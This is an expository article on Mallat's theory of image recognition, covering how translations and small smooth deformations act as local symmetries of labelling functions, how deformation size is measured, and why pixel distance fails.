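# Translations and Small Deformations as Local Symmetries of Images

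## Images as functions and the task of a feature map

A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a shift of three pixels, and usually after a slight stretch or bend. Translations (shifts of the whole picture) and small deformations (smooth warps that move each point a little) are symmetries of image recognition because they change the picture but not the correct answer. They are only *local* symmetries, since a larger warp can turn a handwritten 1 into a 7. Stéphane Mallat based a theory of recognition on these symmetries, first in 2012 for the scattering transform, a fixed network of filters. In *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks* (2016), he used the theory to analyse networks that learn their filters from data. It requires a numerical description of images that changes little, and almost linearly, under a small deformation.

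### Images, labels and features

A digital image is a list of d numbers, one for each pixel or three for each pixel in colour, and d often exceeds a million. For geometry it is easier to interpolate between the pixels and treat the image as a function x(u), which gives the intensity at each point u = (u₁, u₂) of the plane. A shift by a third of a pixel then makes sense, and so does a warp. The size of an image is its L2 norm,

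‖x‖ = (∫ |x(u)|² du)^(1/2),

and the distance between two images is ‖x − x′‖. On a pixel grid the integral becomes a sum, and this is the ordinary Euclidean distance between two lists of numbers, or "pixel distance" for short. The inner product ⟨x, x′⟩ = ∫ x(u) x′(u) du measures how far two images overlap. Two images with inner product zero are orthogonal.

The labelling function f gives each image its correct class or, in a regression problem, its correct value. A learner knows f only on the training images and has to approximate it everywhere else. The usual way is to split the work. A feature map Φ turns the image into a vector of features φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on, and a linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

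⟨Φ(x), w⟩ = Σ wₖ φₖ(x).

With two classes, the sign of this score gives the predicted class. The classifier is so simple that nearly all the difficulty lies in choosing Φ. Researchers still evaluate feature maps by training linear classifiers on their features. Such classifiers reach 99.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% on CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, using features from a large network trained without labels and described in *DINOv3* (2025). *Growing to See* (2026) also freezes the features and trains a single linear layer to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

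### The vocabulary of symmetry

A *group* is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo without leaving the set. The shifts of the plane form a group, and so do the four quarter-turns of a square picture. A group *acts* on images when each member g turns an image x into another image, written g.x. If g moves the points of the plane, *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) defines the new image by (g.x)(u) = x(g⁻¹u). For a shift by a vector v, this gives x(u − v), so the new image has at u the intensity that the old one had at u − v.

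The *orbit* of an image is the set of all images obtained by applying the group's transformations to it. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) gives the example of the *Mona Lisa* under quarter-turns, where the orbit has four pictures. Under shifts, the orbit is a continuous family of pictures with two parameters, horizontal and vertical displacement.

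A function h is *invariant* if h(g.x) = h(x). For example, the answer to "is there a cat?" stays the same wherever the cat sits in the frame. A function h is *equivariant* if h(g.x) = g.h(x), so the output moves with the input. A mask that marks the cat's pixels, for instance, should shift when the cat does. Mallat calls this property "covariant", and some signal-processing textbooks confusingly write "shift-invariant" when they mean equivariant.

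Finally, h is *Lipschitz continuous* if some constant C satisfies ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ C‖x − x′‖ for every pair of images x and x′. Doubling an image's contrast is Lipschitz with C = 2. Thresholding each pixel to black or white is not Lipschitz, because a tiny change in a grey near the threshold can flip the pixel from black to white.

### Contraction and separation

Learning f would be easy if every new image had a close match in the training set, but in high dimension it seldom does. The number of samples needed to fill a volume evenly grows exponentially with the dimension, as Mallat points out, while the number of training samples tends to grow only linearly. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training photographs. Cropped to 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, each is a list of 150,528 numbers. Splitting the range of each of just 21 of those numbers in half gives 2,097,152 cells, which is more than the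 number of photographs.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that above about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost surely falls outside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex set that contains them. A learner is then not interpolating between known points in any ordinary sense. *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (Peng, Gui and Wu, 2024) finds that nearest-neighbour search with three classical distances becomes meaningless as the dimension rises.

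Real images may not fill the space of all pixel patterns. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that in seven popular datasets, including ImageNet, images vary in far fewer independent directions than they have pixels. Mallat instead assumes that images occupy an open region of the full d-dimensional space, not a low-dimensional surface inside it. The disagreement matters less here than it might seem, because even thirty independent directions, each cut in half, give more than a billion cells.

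How well pixel distance identifies similar images depends on the dataset. *t-SNE-CUDA* (2018) includes a map of CIFAR-10 made from raw pixels (3,072 numbers per image), and images that are close in pixel space often belong to many different classes. MNIST's handwritten digits, by contrast, have a clear neighbour structure under the same distance.

So the feature map has to *contract*: it should bring together images that differ only in ways that do not affect the label. It also has to *separate*, meaning that Φ(x) ≠ Φ(x′) whenever f(x) ≠ f(x′). Without separation no classifier, linear or otherwise, could recover f from the features. Mallat strengthens the requirement so that the features of different images are well spaced as well as different. For regression there must be some ε > 0 with

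‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≥ ε |f(x) − f(x′)| for all x and x′.

One can then write f(x) = f₀(Φ(x)) with a function f₀ that is Lipschitz with constant 1/ε, so a small error in the features causes at most a proportionate error in the value. For classification the condition becomes a margin:

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≥ ε whenever f(x) ≠ f(x′).

Each requirement is trivial to meet alone, so the interesting problem is to meet both at once. The identity map Φ(x) = x discards no information, but it does not contract anything either. Average brightness has the same value for every shifted copy of an image, but it also fails to distinguish most classes.

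The margin condition makes sense only if the set of admissible images has gaps between the classes, with ambiguous pictures left out. An artist can morph a 4 into a 9 through a continuous series of pictures, and somewhere along the series the label switches between two pictures that are arbitrarily close. No continuous Φ can keep those two a distance ε apart.

A margin does not guarantee that a *linear* classifier will work. Two concentric rings of points can have a gap between them, but no straight line separates them. The feature map must also flatten the curved sets on which f is constant, which Mallat calls linearisation.

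### Where pixel distance goes wrong

Take a grating of vertical stripes with a period of 8 pixels, x(u) = cos(2πu₁/8), with intensity measured from mid-grey and a window that holds a whole number of periods. A horizontal shift g by s pixels moves it by

‖g.x − x‖ = 2 |sin(πs/8)| ‖x‖.

Shifting the grating x by one pixel gives an image at distance 0.77‖x‖ from x. A two-pixel shift gives a distance of 1.41‖x‖, which is the distance from x to any orthogonal image of the same norm. At four pixels, half a period, the light stripes lie exactly where the dark ones were, so the shifted image is the negative of x. Its distance from x is 2‖x‖, the largest possible for an image of the same norm. A blank grey image is at distance ‖x‖, so it is much closer to x than the grating shifted by half a period. The distance does not grow steadily with the shift, since it returns to zero at eight pixels.

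Stripes are an extreme case, but a single edge causes a subtler problem. Let the image be a unit square with intensity 0 (black) to the left of a vertical line and 1 (white) to the right. Shifting the line sideways by s changes the intensity by 1 in a strip of width s and height 1, and nowhere else. The squared distance between the two images is therefore s, and the distance is √s. If the square is 256 pixels wide, a one-pixel shift changes the image by a distance of 1/16. A quarter-pixel shift changes it by 1/32, so cutting the shift to a quarter only halves the distance.

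Because of this square root, the orbit has no tangent. A curve has a tangent at a point if the displacement divided by the step approaches a limit as the step shrinks, but here the ratio is √s/s = 1/√s, which grows without bound. The length of the path also grows without bound as the steps get smaller. Moving the edge across the whole square in 256 steps gives a path of length 256 × 1/16 = 16, although its ends are only a distance 1 apart, and four times as many steps give 32. Successive steps change strips that do not overlap, so the inner product of their displacements is zero and the path turns through a right angle at every step, however small the steps are. Mathematicians call such a curve a crinkled arc.

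Donoho and Grimes (2005), in *Image manifolds which are isometric to Euclidean space*, state that the translations of any image with edges form a continuous but non-differentiable surface in the space of images, and that paths on this surface have infinite length. Their running example is a black disk on a white ground. For small shifts, the two positions of the disk differ on a pair of crescents whose area is proportional to the shift, so the distance between the images grows as the square root of the shift, as before. For a Gaussian blob, which is smooth, the length of the shortest path between two positions is instead proportional to the shift. The two cases differ in a bound from *Alignment of Density Maps in Wasserstein Distance* (2023), which deals with three-dimensional volumes. This bound on how far a shift can move an image includes the image's largest gradient as a factor, which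 is infinite at a sharp edge.

In *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds*, Wakin, Donoho and colleagues (2005) fitted flat planes to small neighbourhoods of the disk's orbit. On a differentiable surface, these planes would converge to the tangent plane as the neighbourhoods shrank. For the disk, they kept turning into new dimensions, by about 30° when the radius shrank from 1/4 to 1/8. Reparametrizing the orbit does not remove this effect. The turning must eventually stop in a real picture, which has finitely many pixels, but Wakin and colleagues note that it continues down to the finest scale. *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* (2011) concludes that a linear approximation to such an orbit is inaccurate even over a small neighbourhood. The disk is still used as a hard case, and *BrowNNe* (2024) includes recovering its position as a test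 problem.

Blurring an image with a Gaussian filter softens its edges, which gives the orbit tangents again. Wakin and colleagues used this to locate a disk in a 256 × 256 image. They started from a guess that was off by 0.15 and 0.19 in the two coordinates, blurred heavily, corrected the guess along the tangent plane, then repeated the correction with less blur. After four rounds the errors were below a millionth, compared with a pixel width of about 0.004. However, a fixed blur wide enough to handle large shifts also removes fine detail that may distinguish one class from another, so contraction again reduces separation. Even in blurred images, the orbit changes direction abruptly when a square starts to slide out of the frame.

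Pixel averages also go wrong. The midpoint between a picture of a cat and its shifted copy shows two faint cats instead of one cat halfway between. For the edge, the midpoint has a grey band that no position of the edge would produce. For the grating and its copy four pixels along, the midpoint is blank grey. Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015), in *Geodesics of learned representations*, computed shortest paths between pairs of images under various representations. For raw pixels, the path from a picture to its translated copy is a cross-fade, in which nothing moves. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) traces the failure of pixel averages to the use of Euclidean geometry, and there is no reason to expect that geometry to suit images.

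That last case shows that a linear classifier on raw pixels cannot do even the very easy task of telling a grating from a blank grey picture. Suppose it labels the grating "striped" in both positions because both images score above zero. Its score for the midpoint of two images is the average of their scores, even if the classifier includes a constant term. The midpoint of the two gratings, which is blank grey, therefore also scores above zero and gets the label "striped". No choice of weights avoids this, so the feature map has to be non-linear.

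Training images have too few close neighbours for us to find the right non-linear map by studying how f varies around each one. Mallat instead looks for transformations that leave f unchanged around every image. A shift is a natural candidate because we can apply it to any image, including images that no training set contains.

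## Translations and deformations, and how their size is measured

The translation group contains one shift, g.x(u) = x(u − g), for each vector g = (g₁, g₂) in the plane. The size of a shift is the length |g|, measured here in pixels.

Mallat considers translations weak symmetries because they have so few parameters. If shifting an image never changes its label, that removes only two directions of variation out of what may be a million. Small deformations constrain the labelling function much more, because they can move each point of the image by a different amount.

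### Displacement fields

A *displacement field* τ assigns a vector τ(u) to every point u of the plane. The deformed image is

L_τ x(u) = x(u − τ(u)).

The intensity of the new image at u is the intensity of the old image at u − τ(u). A detail at p in the old image therefore appears in the new one at the point u for which u − τ(u) = p. If τ is the same vector everywhere, the deformation is a translation.

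Such a field can have any number of parameters. Suppose an image is 256 pixels wide and the field contains only waves with periods of at least 32 pixels along each axis. Each of the two components of τ then has 17 × 17 = 289 free coefficients, so the field has 578 parameters, while a shift has two. Allowing periods down to 16 pixels raises the count to 2,178. *Learning Stable Group Invariant Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2013) draws the same contrast, and argues that invariance to a low-dimensional group is too weak on its own because much of the variability of real signals lies outside the group.

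Some displacement fields fold the plane over itself, and no second warp can undo this. For example, let the horizontal displacement be 2 sin(2πu₁/8) and the vertical displacement be zero. The new image at u₁ = −2, 0 and 2 then copies the old image at u₁ = 0. A thin vertical line at u₁ = 0 in the old image therefore appears three times in the new one, and the picture around the middle copy is reversed left to right.

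### Why a small gradient prevents folding

Whether a field folds the plane depends on how fast it varies from point to point. The *Jacobian* ∇τ(u) is the 2 × 2 matrix of the partial derivatives of τ at u. Its norm |∇τ(u)| is the largest factor by which the matrix lengthens a vector, and ‖∇τ‖∞ is the largest value of that norm over the whole plane. Writing L for ‖∇τ‖∞, any two points u and v satisfy

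|τ(u) − τ(v)| ≤ L |u − v|.

If L is below 1, the warp has an inverse. That is, for each old point p, exactly one new point u satisfies u − τ(u) = p, or equivalently u = p + τ(u). To find u, one can start from any guess, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. Each round multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most L, so the guesses converge to the same point from any start, and that point is the only solution. Nicola and Trapasso (2022), in *Stability of the scattering transform for deformations with minimal regularity*, use this argument for L up to 1/2 and add that the inverse map lengthens distances by a factor of at most 1/(1 − L), which is at most 2 for such L.

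The inverse is also smooth, by the inverse function theorem, because the derivative of u − τ(u) is invertible everywhere. This derivative is the matrix I − ∇τ(u), where I is the identity. If it sent a non-zero vector w to zero, ∇τ(u)w would equal w, which is impossible because ∇τ(u) shortens every non-zero vector. A smooth field with L below 1 therefore always gives a diffeomorphism.

The folding field above has L = 2 × 2π/8 = 1.57, but a value above 1 does not always mean a fold. A quarter-turn of the picture has L = √2 and is invertible. The choice of matrix norm also matters. If all four entries of ∇τ equal 0.5 everywhere, the warp collapses a diagonal line to a point. The norm defined above equals 1 for that matrix, so the condition excludes it, whereas only requiring each entry to be below 1 would allow it.

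The same inequality limits how much the warp changes distances:

(1 − L)|u − v| ≤ |(u − τ(u)) − (v − τ(v))| ≤ (1 + L)|u − v|.

These are the factors 1 ± ‖∇τ‖∞ in Mallat's 2016 paper. They apply to distances going from the new image back to the old one, because the new image copies its value at u from the point u − τ(u) in the old image. The factors from old to new are 1/(1 + L) and 1/(1 − L). With L = 0.5, two details 12 pixels apart in the old image end up between 8 and 24 pixels apart in the new one.

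### Shift, stretching, rotation and shear

Close to a point u₀, a smooth field is nearly a constant plus a linear part:

τ(u) ≈ τ(u₀) + ∇τ(u₀)(u − u₀).

The constant shifts the neighbourhood of u₀ as a block. Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*, who apply random deformations to images to test trained networks, split the linear part into stretching, rotation and shear. If the rows of the Jacobian are (a, b) and (c, d), the split is

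∇τ = ½(a + d) I + ½(c − b) R + S,

where R is the matrix of a quarter-turn and S is what remains, a symmetric matrix whose diagonal entries add up to zero. The first term enlarges or shrinks the neighbourhood equally in all directions, and a coefficient of 0.05 enlarges it by about 5%. The second rotates it, by an angle in radians close to the coefficient when that is small. The matrix S is a shear that stretches the neighbourhood along one axis and compresses it along the perpendicular axis. It takes two numbers, one for the direction of the axis and one for the strength. With the two coordinates of the shift, six numbers describe what a deformation does near a point.

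Slanted handwriting combines rotation and shear. Moving each row sideways by k pixels for each pixel of height gives a Jacobian with b = k and zeros elsewhere. This is the sum of a clockwise rotation by about k/2 and a shear of the same strength.

### The size of a deformation

Mallat's 2016 paper combines the displacement and the gradient in one number:

size of τ = 2^(−J)‖τ‖∞ + ‖∇τ‖∞.

Here ‖τ‖∞ is the largest displacement in the picture. It is a length, but the gradient is a pure number (pixels of displacement per pixel of distance), so the two cannot be added directly. Dividing the displacement by a reference length of 2^J pixels makes it a pure number too. A shift of 2^J pixels then counts as 1, which is also the gradient at which invertibility is no longer certain.

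Mallat describes the reference length, 2^J, as the range of translations over which a feature map should linearise small deformations. In the feature maps he builds, 2^J is the width of the averaging window. A wider window makes a given shift matter less.

The following table gives the size of four deformations of an image 256 pixels wide. The two sine fields displace points horizontally by 2 sin(2πu₁/P), where P is the period.

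| Deformation | Largest displacement, in pixels | Largest gradient | Size for 2^J = 16 | Size for 2^J = 64 | Size for J = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 2 pixels | 2 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Sine field, period 256 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Sine field, period 32 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Rotation by 10° about the centre | 31.6 | 0.17 | 2.15 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The first three move no point by more than 2 pixels, so they differ only in the gradient. At period 256 the sine field changes local distances by about 5%, which is hard to notice. At period 32 it compresses some parts of the picture to 72% of their width and stretches others to 165%.

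None of these numbers depends on the image, because deformation size measures how far points move relative to 2^J and to each other. A 2-pixel shift has size 0.125 whether it acts on a blank wall or on the grating with a period of 8 pixels. Pixel distance instead measures how much a particular image changes, and for the grating this shift gives a distance of 1.41‖x‖.

The rotation has the same gradient everywhere, 2 sin(5°) ≈ 0.17, well below that of the faster sine field. Its displacement is 0.17 times the distance from the centre, so the centre does not move, the middle of each side moves by 22 pixels, and the corners move by almost 32. For 2^J = 16, these displacements account for nearly all of the rotation's size. In a digit image of 28 × 28 pixels, the corners move by only 3.5 pixels, and the same rotation has size 0.39. On an unbounded plane, the displacement grows without limit, so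 the size is infinite for every finite J.

Setting J = ∞ removes the displacement term. All shifts then have size zero, and the rotation has size 0.17 in a frame of any width. The size now measures how far a deformation is from being a shift, rather than how far it is from doing nothing, so Mallat calls this version globally invariant to translations.

*Geometric Deep Learning* uses a measure of this kind, the integral of |∇τ(u)|² over the image, which is also zero for shifts. It measures the total stretching, whereas ‖∇τ‖∞ measures the stretching at the worst point. If the sine field of period 32 acts only on a patch of 32 × 32 pixels and fades out smoothly around it, ‖∇τ‖∞ stays about the same, but the integral falls to roughly 1/64 of its previous value. The integral may be closer to how damaged the picture looks. However, the image can still fold in a small area when the integral is low,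 whereas it cannot fold anywhere if ‖∇τ‖∞ is below 1.

Some versions of the bound don't fix the relative weight of the two terms. In *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations* (2017), the bound on how far the features move is (C₁‖∇τ‖∞ + C₂‖τ‖∞)‖x‖, where C₂ takes the place of 2^(−J).

### The second-derivative term

Mallat's *Group Invariant Scattering* (2011), the preprint of the 2012 paper on the scattering transform, has a third term, ‖Hτ‖∞, which measures how quickly the local stretching changes from place to place. Hτ is the Hessian of τ, which contains its second derivatives.

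The third term comes from an approximation in the proof. The scattering transform analyzes an image with wavelets, which are small oscillating filters of various widths. To find how a deformation changes the output of one filter, Mallat replaces τ by its linear approximation around a point, as in the split above. At a distance r from that point, the approximation is wrong by at most ‖Hτ‖∞ r²/2. For a filter of width w, the error is therefore about w‖Hτ‖∞/2 as a fraction of the width. This is negligible if the stretching is nearly constant across the filter. When the stretching changes a lot within that distance, the linear approximation fails, and the third term accounts for the error.

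The extra term depends on the unit of length. For the sine field of period 32, it is 0.08 when lengths are measured in pixels and about 20 when they are measured in image widths, while the gradient is 0.39 in both cases. Nicola and Trapasso conclude from a similar dimensional argument that the right bound should contain only the two terms of the 2016 definition, but they could not prove it and in 2022 considered the problem out of reach. They did prove a bound that replaces the second derivatives with a weaker measure of how quickly the Jacobian varies, which matters for rough deformations.

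So the two-term size is somewhat simpler than what the existing proofs support, although the 2016 paper cites the earlier proof when using this size. The third term makes little difference for deformations that vary slowly compared with the filters. The two-term version is enough for understanding what "small" means, but the three-term version is the one to check when relying on a theorem.

### Deformable templates

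The idea of comparing images through warps predates its use in neural network theory. *Soliton Dynamics in Computational Anatomy*, by Holm, Ratnanather and colleagues, credits Ulf Grenander with bringing group actions into image analysis through the *deformable template*. A template is one typical picture, such as a scan of a healthy brain. The warps in a chosen group turn it into a family of pictures, called the template's orbit. To describe a new patient's scan, one looks for the warp that turns the template into that scan. This warp records how the patient's anatomy differs from the typical one.

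*Shape analysis via gradient flows on diffeomorphism groups* (2022) cites several early works: Grenander's book *General Pattern Theory* (1993), a 1995 report by Alain Trouvé on an infinite-dimensional group approach to pattern recognition, and a 1998 paper by Dupuis, Grenander and Miller that treats image matching as a minimisation problem. According to *Overview of the Geometries of Shape Spaces and Diffeomorphism Groups* (2013), Grenander's pattern theory explains changes of shape by a group of deformations acting on the shape.

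Matching a template to a scan requires a way to tell which of two warps is smaller, even when both are large. Mallat's number is not well suited to this because it can give a warp and its inverse different sizes, whereas a true distance would give them the same size. For example, enlarging a picture to twice its size means copying from u/2, so τ(u) = u/2 and the gradient has size 0.5. Shrinking it back means copying from 2u, so τ(u) = −u and the gradient has size 1.

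Trouvé and Laurent Younes worked with metrics that have this property. *Soliton Dynamics*, which they wrote with Holm and a colleague, describes the construction, which follows the whole deformation over time and not only its end result. At each time t, the velocities of all the points in the picture form a field v_t. The energy of the motion is the integral over time of |v_t|², for a norm that penalises velocity fields that are not smooth. The distance between template and target comes from the motion with the least energy that leads from one to the other. The contribution of each instant to the energy depends only on the current velocities and not on how much deformation has already taken place, a property called right-invariance. The reversed motion therefore has the same energy as the original.

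This construction also keeps large warps from folding. If the norm requires the velocities to be continuously differentiable and the film's total energy is finite, the film always ends in a diffeomorphism, however far the points have travelled. The gradient condition guarantees this only for warps with L below 1. *Pattern theory* describes the geometry behind these metrics, in which the diffeomorphisms form a curved, infinite-dimensional space and the lowest-energy films are its shortest paths.

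Holm and colleagues regard such distances as the natural extension of a penalty first defined for small deformations. Mallat considers only small deformations. His 2011 paper cites Trouvé and Younes's *Local Geometry of Deformable Templates* (2005) for the claim that small diffeomorphisms preserve the information in an image. He needs only a number computed from τ for the right-hand side of an inequality, so he doesn't have to use films of the deformation or search for the path with the smallest penalty.

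### Changes that no smooth warp produces

A diffeomorphism rearranges the intensities of a picture without adding or removing any. *Overview of the Geometries of Shape Spaces and Diffeomorphism Groups* notes that the action on grey-scale images is therefore far from transitive, meaning that not every image can be warped into every other. For example, a picture of two black disks on white cannot be warped into a picture of three. For the same reason, diffeomorphisms cannot represent several everyday changes that leave a picture's label unchanged.

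Occlusion replaces part of an image with new content, as when a hand covers part of a face. No displacement field can copy the hand from a picture that did not contain it. Many ordinary changes of viewpoint also involve occlusion, which is why *Visual Scene Representations* (2014) treats the two together.

When a camera moves sideways, near objects move further across the picture than distant ones, an effect called parallax. If a person in the foreground moves by 6 pixels and the wall behind by 1, the displacement field jumps by 5 pixels at the person's outline, where its gradient is infinite. A strip of wall 5 pixels wide disappears on one side of the person, and a new strip comes into view on the other. A diffeomorphism could only fill the new strip with a stretched copy of the wall next to it.

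Away from the outlines where one object hides another, warps describe changes of viewpoint quite well. *On the Design and Analysis of Multiple View Descriptors* (Dong, Balzer and colleagues, 2013) models each photograph of a fixed scene as a warp of one surface pattern, followed by a change of contrast and some noise. The model is limited to matt surfaces in constant diffuse light, away from those outlines. Even there, the warp depends on both the surface's shape and the camera's position, so the same camera movement deforms the images of a ball and a box differently.

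When a pen skips partway through a handwritten 3, the gap splits the ink into two pieces. A diffeomorphism preserves the number of connected pieces and enclosed holes, so it can neither open nor close the gap. Some people close the top of a 4 and others leave it open, and a diffeomorphism cannot turn one form into the other either. Readers hardly notice the difference, but no displacement field, small or large, maps one picture to the other.

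Turning up a lamp changes the intensities in an image without moving any points. A warp cannot brighten a uniformly grey picture, for example, because every warp of it is the same grey picture. Dong and colleagues therefore model brightness separately, by applying an increasing function to the intensities after the warp. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) calls such contrast changes a coarse model of illumination. They do not cover highlights on shiny surfaces or light that one object reflects onto another.

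The template approach can be extended to some of these cases. In what Trouvé and Younes call *metamorphoses*, the template itself may change while it deforms, with an added penalty for the change. Mallat's deformation size measures only the movement of points, so a bound based on it does not limit the effect of a shadow or a missing piece of a stroke.

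## Local and global symmetries of a labelling function

With a measure of deformation size, one can say exactly what it means for a small enough warp to leave a label unchanged. Mallat gives two definitions, one strict and one weaker. Let Ω be the set of admissible images, on which the labelling function f is defined. A *global symmetry* of f is an invertible operator g from Ω to Ω, often a non-linear one, with

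f(g.x) = f(x) for every x in Ω.

The weaker definition needs a group G of transformations and a number |g|_G for the distance of each member g from the identity, the transformation that changes nothing. For shifts this is the length of the shift, and for diffeomorphisms it is the deformation size. G is a *group of local symmetries* of f if every x in Ω has some C_x > 0 such that

f(g.x) = f(x) for every g in G with |g|_G < C_x.

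The number C_x is the *local range* of x. It can differ from image to image and can be arbitrarily small, but not zero. The term "local symmetries" is slightly misleading, because most members of a group of local symmetries may well change f, and only those close to the identity have to preserve it.

For example, f might label images of a single dot by whether the dot lies to the left or right of a vertical line. A dot 30 pixels from the line keeps its label under every shift shorter than 30 pixels, so its range is 30. A dot 1 pixel from the line has a range of 1. If Ω excludes images with the dot exactly on the line, every image has a positive range, but a sideways shift of 60 pixels changes many labels. If f instead gives the dot's horizontal coordinate, any sideways shift changes it, so shifts are not local symmetries.

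### Why small transformations do not form a group

Two global symmetries applied in succession make another:

f(g₁.(g₂.x)) = f(g₂.x) = f(x).

The first equality holds because g₁ preserves f on every image, including g₂.x. Substituting g⁻¹.x for x in the definition shows that the inverse of a global symmetry is also a global symmetry. The global symmetries of f therefore form a group.

For local symmetries the first equality can fail, because g₁ may lie within the range of x but outside the range of g₂.x. For example, the dot that starts 30 pixels from the line could move towards it by 20 pixels, twice. Each shift is shorter than the initial range of 30 pixels, but the first reduces the range to 10, so the second moves the dot across the line.

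A single range for all images would not help, because transformations within the range can combine into one outside it. Two shifts by 3 pixels make a shift by 6, which is outside the set of shifts shorter than 4 pixels. Likewise, two turns of 40° make a turn of 80°, which is outside the set of turns up to 60°. Urbano and Romero (2023), in *Self-Supervised Detection of Perfect and Partial Input-Dependent Symmetries*, note that equivariance to such a subset of a group is in general only approximate. *Geometric Deep Learning* explains that one cannot require exact invariance to small deformations only, since they compose into large ones, and should not require it for all diffeomorphisms, since large ones can change what a picture shows.

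### From local to global along a path

The same difficulty arises when the range varies from image to image. Suppose a continuous path of transformations γ(t) leads from the identity at t = 0 to g at t = 1, and that every image x_t = γ(t).x lies in Ω and has a positive range.

For any time t, the transformation γ(s)γ(t)⁻¹ turns x_t into x_s, and its size goes to zero as s approaches t. Once that size is below the range of x_t, the two images have the same label. So the label is constant on a short time interval around every t.

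It follows that the label never changes. If it did, there would be a time T up to which it kept its starting value and beyond which it did not. But the label is constant on some interval around T, which includes earlier times with the starting value, so it also keeps that value for a while after T. This contradicts the choice of T. Hence f(g.x) = f(x).

The path to a shift consists of shifts by a growing fraction of the full distance. For a smooth warp whose largest gradient L is below 1, the path scales the displacement field τ by t at time t. Every stage is a diffeomorphism, because the gradient of tτ is at most tL, which is below 1. The step from time t to time s moves no point by more than |s − t|‖τ‖∞/(1 − L), and if τ has bounded second derivatives, the gradient of the step's displacement also goes to zero as s approaches t. Composing several such warps gives larger ones, but never a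 mirror image, because the determinant of the Jacobian would have to change sign and would pass through zero on the way. The argument therefore leaves open whether f assigns different labels to a "b" and a "d".

If the local definition is read literally, so that every shift maps Ω to itself and every image has a positive range, it is therefore no weaker than the global one. *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning* (2023) contains the corresponding theorem for differentiable functions. A function is invariant to a connected group exactly when its derivative along each of the group's generators is zero everywhere. If the group has several disconnected parts, as rotations and reflections together do, one must also check invariance under a single transformation from each remaining part. Class labels have no derivative where they jump, so the argument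 above uses ranges instead.

### A 4 that becomes a 9

A continuous series of smooth warps can turn a handwritten 4 with a closed top into a 9 by rounding its triangle into a loop and pushing the stub of the crossbar back into the stem. This is possible because both digits consist of one piece of ink with one hole. Lecture notes from the German university FAU give a similar example, in which a large diffeomorphism turns a 1 into a 2.

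The label is 4 at the start and 9 at the end, so one of the two assumptions must be false. Some picture on the way either lies outside Ω or has range zero. If all the pictures have labels, the one at the switching time T has range zero. Arbitrarily close to it there are pictures labelled 4 and pictures labelled something else, so whatever its own label is, a tiny warp can change it.

Images just before the point where their label switches have a small positive range. For shifts, the range of an image is the length of the shortest shift that changes its label (or the limit of such lengths). It is like the margin between classes, except that it is measured by the size of a transformation instead of pixel distance.

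Researchers have produced many pictures that lie between two digits. Ambiguous-MNIST is a collection made by mixing the internal codes of two digits in a generative network and decoding the mixture. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) samples the collection's 10,608 distinct pictures to record how unsure people are about such digits. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) describes a generated picture in which the top bar of a 7 sits on a 0, so both digits are plainly visible. In another, meant to lie between 1 and 4, neither digit is clear, and some people might not accept it as a digit at all.

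These pictures were made by mixing rather than warping. No diffeomorphism turns a 0 into a 7 without a hole, so the first picture does not lie on a path of the kind described above. The pictures are still evidence that people cannot clearly label some images between classes, which is enough for the argument. Machines may place the boundary between classes differently than people do. One generated picture looks like an ordinary 0 to most people, but the generator's own checking network gave the class 1 a high probability, apparently because of a faint slanted line inside the 0.

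### Two repairs

One solution is to remove the doubtful pictures from Ω. Shifts and warps then no longer map Ω to itself, and the local condition has to hold only for transformations that keep the image in Ω. The path from 4 to 9 now crosses a gap, and the argument can't continue past its edge. This is consistent with the margin condition on feature maps, which already required gaps between classes. It fits some collections better than others. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* reports that realistic ambiguity is impossible between most classes of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. A continuous change from a boot to a shirt would have to leave the set of realistic clothes, whereas a change from a 4 to a 9 passes through shapes that people might write.

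Once the ambiguous images are excluded, however, a positive range is a very weak property. Suppose every remaining image has a small neighbourhood in pixel space on which the label is constant. Then *any* group whose small members change images only slightly has positive ranges, even the group that adds multiples of a fixed noise pattern. Shifts and warps are special because they can move an image a long way in pixel space without changing its label. For example, shifting a striped grating by half a period moves it as far in pixel distance as an image of the same norm can go, but it is still a striped grating. The useful information is therefore the size of C_x, which the definition does not specify.

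The other repair keeps every image and gives up exact equality. *Geometric Deep Learning* calls a function stable if

‖f(g.x) − f(x)‖ ≤ C c(g) ‖x‖,

where the cost c(g) is zero for the exact symmetries, such as shifts, and measures how far g is from them otherwise. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) adopts the same inequality for galaxies, whose images gravitational lensing can warp slightly without making them different galaxies. *Learning Stable Group Invariant Representations with Convolutional Networks* adds the size of the shift itself to the cost, so that shifts too count as approximate symmetries. The weight of one term against the other then decides how local the invariance is.

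Under such a bound, changes can still add up along a path. If a classifier's score moves by at most 0.05 at each step, it can go from +1 for a clear 4 to −1 for a clear 9 in 40 or more steps. The class label cannot obey such a bound, because when it changes, it jumps, however short the step. The bound makes sense for a quantity that varies continuously, such as a score, the share of readers who see a 4, or the features a classifier uses. Mallat's theory applies the bound to the features.

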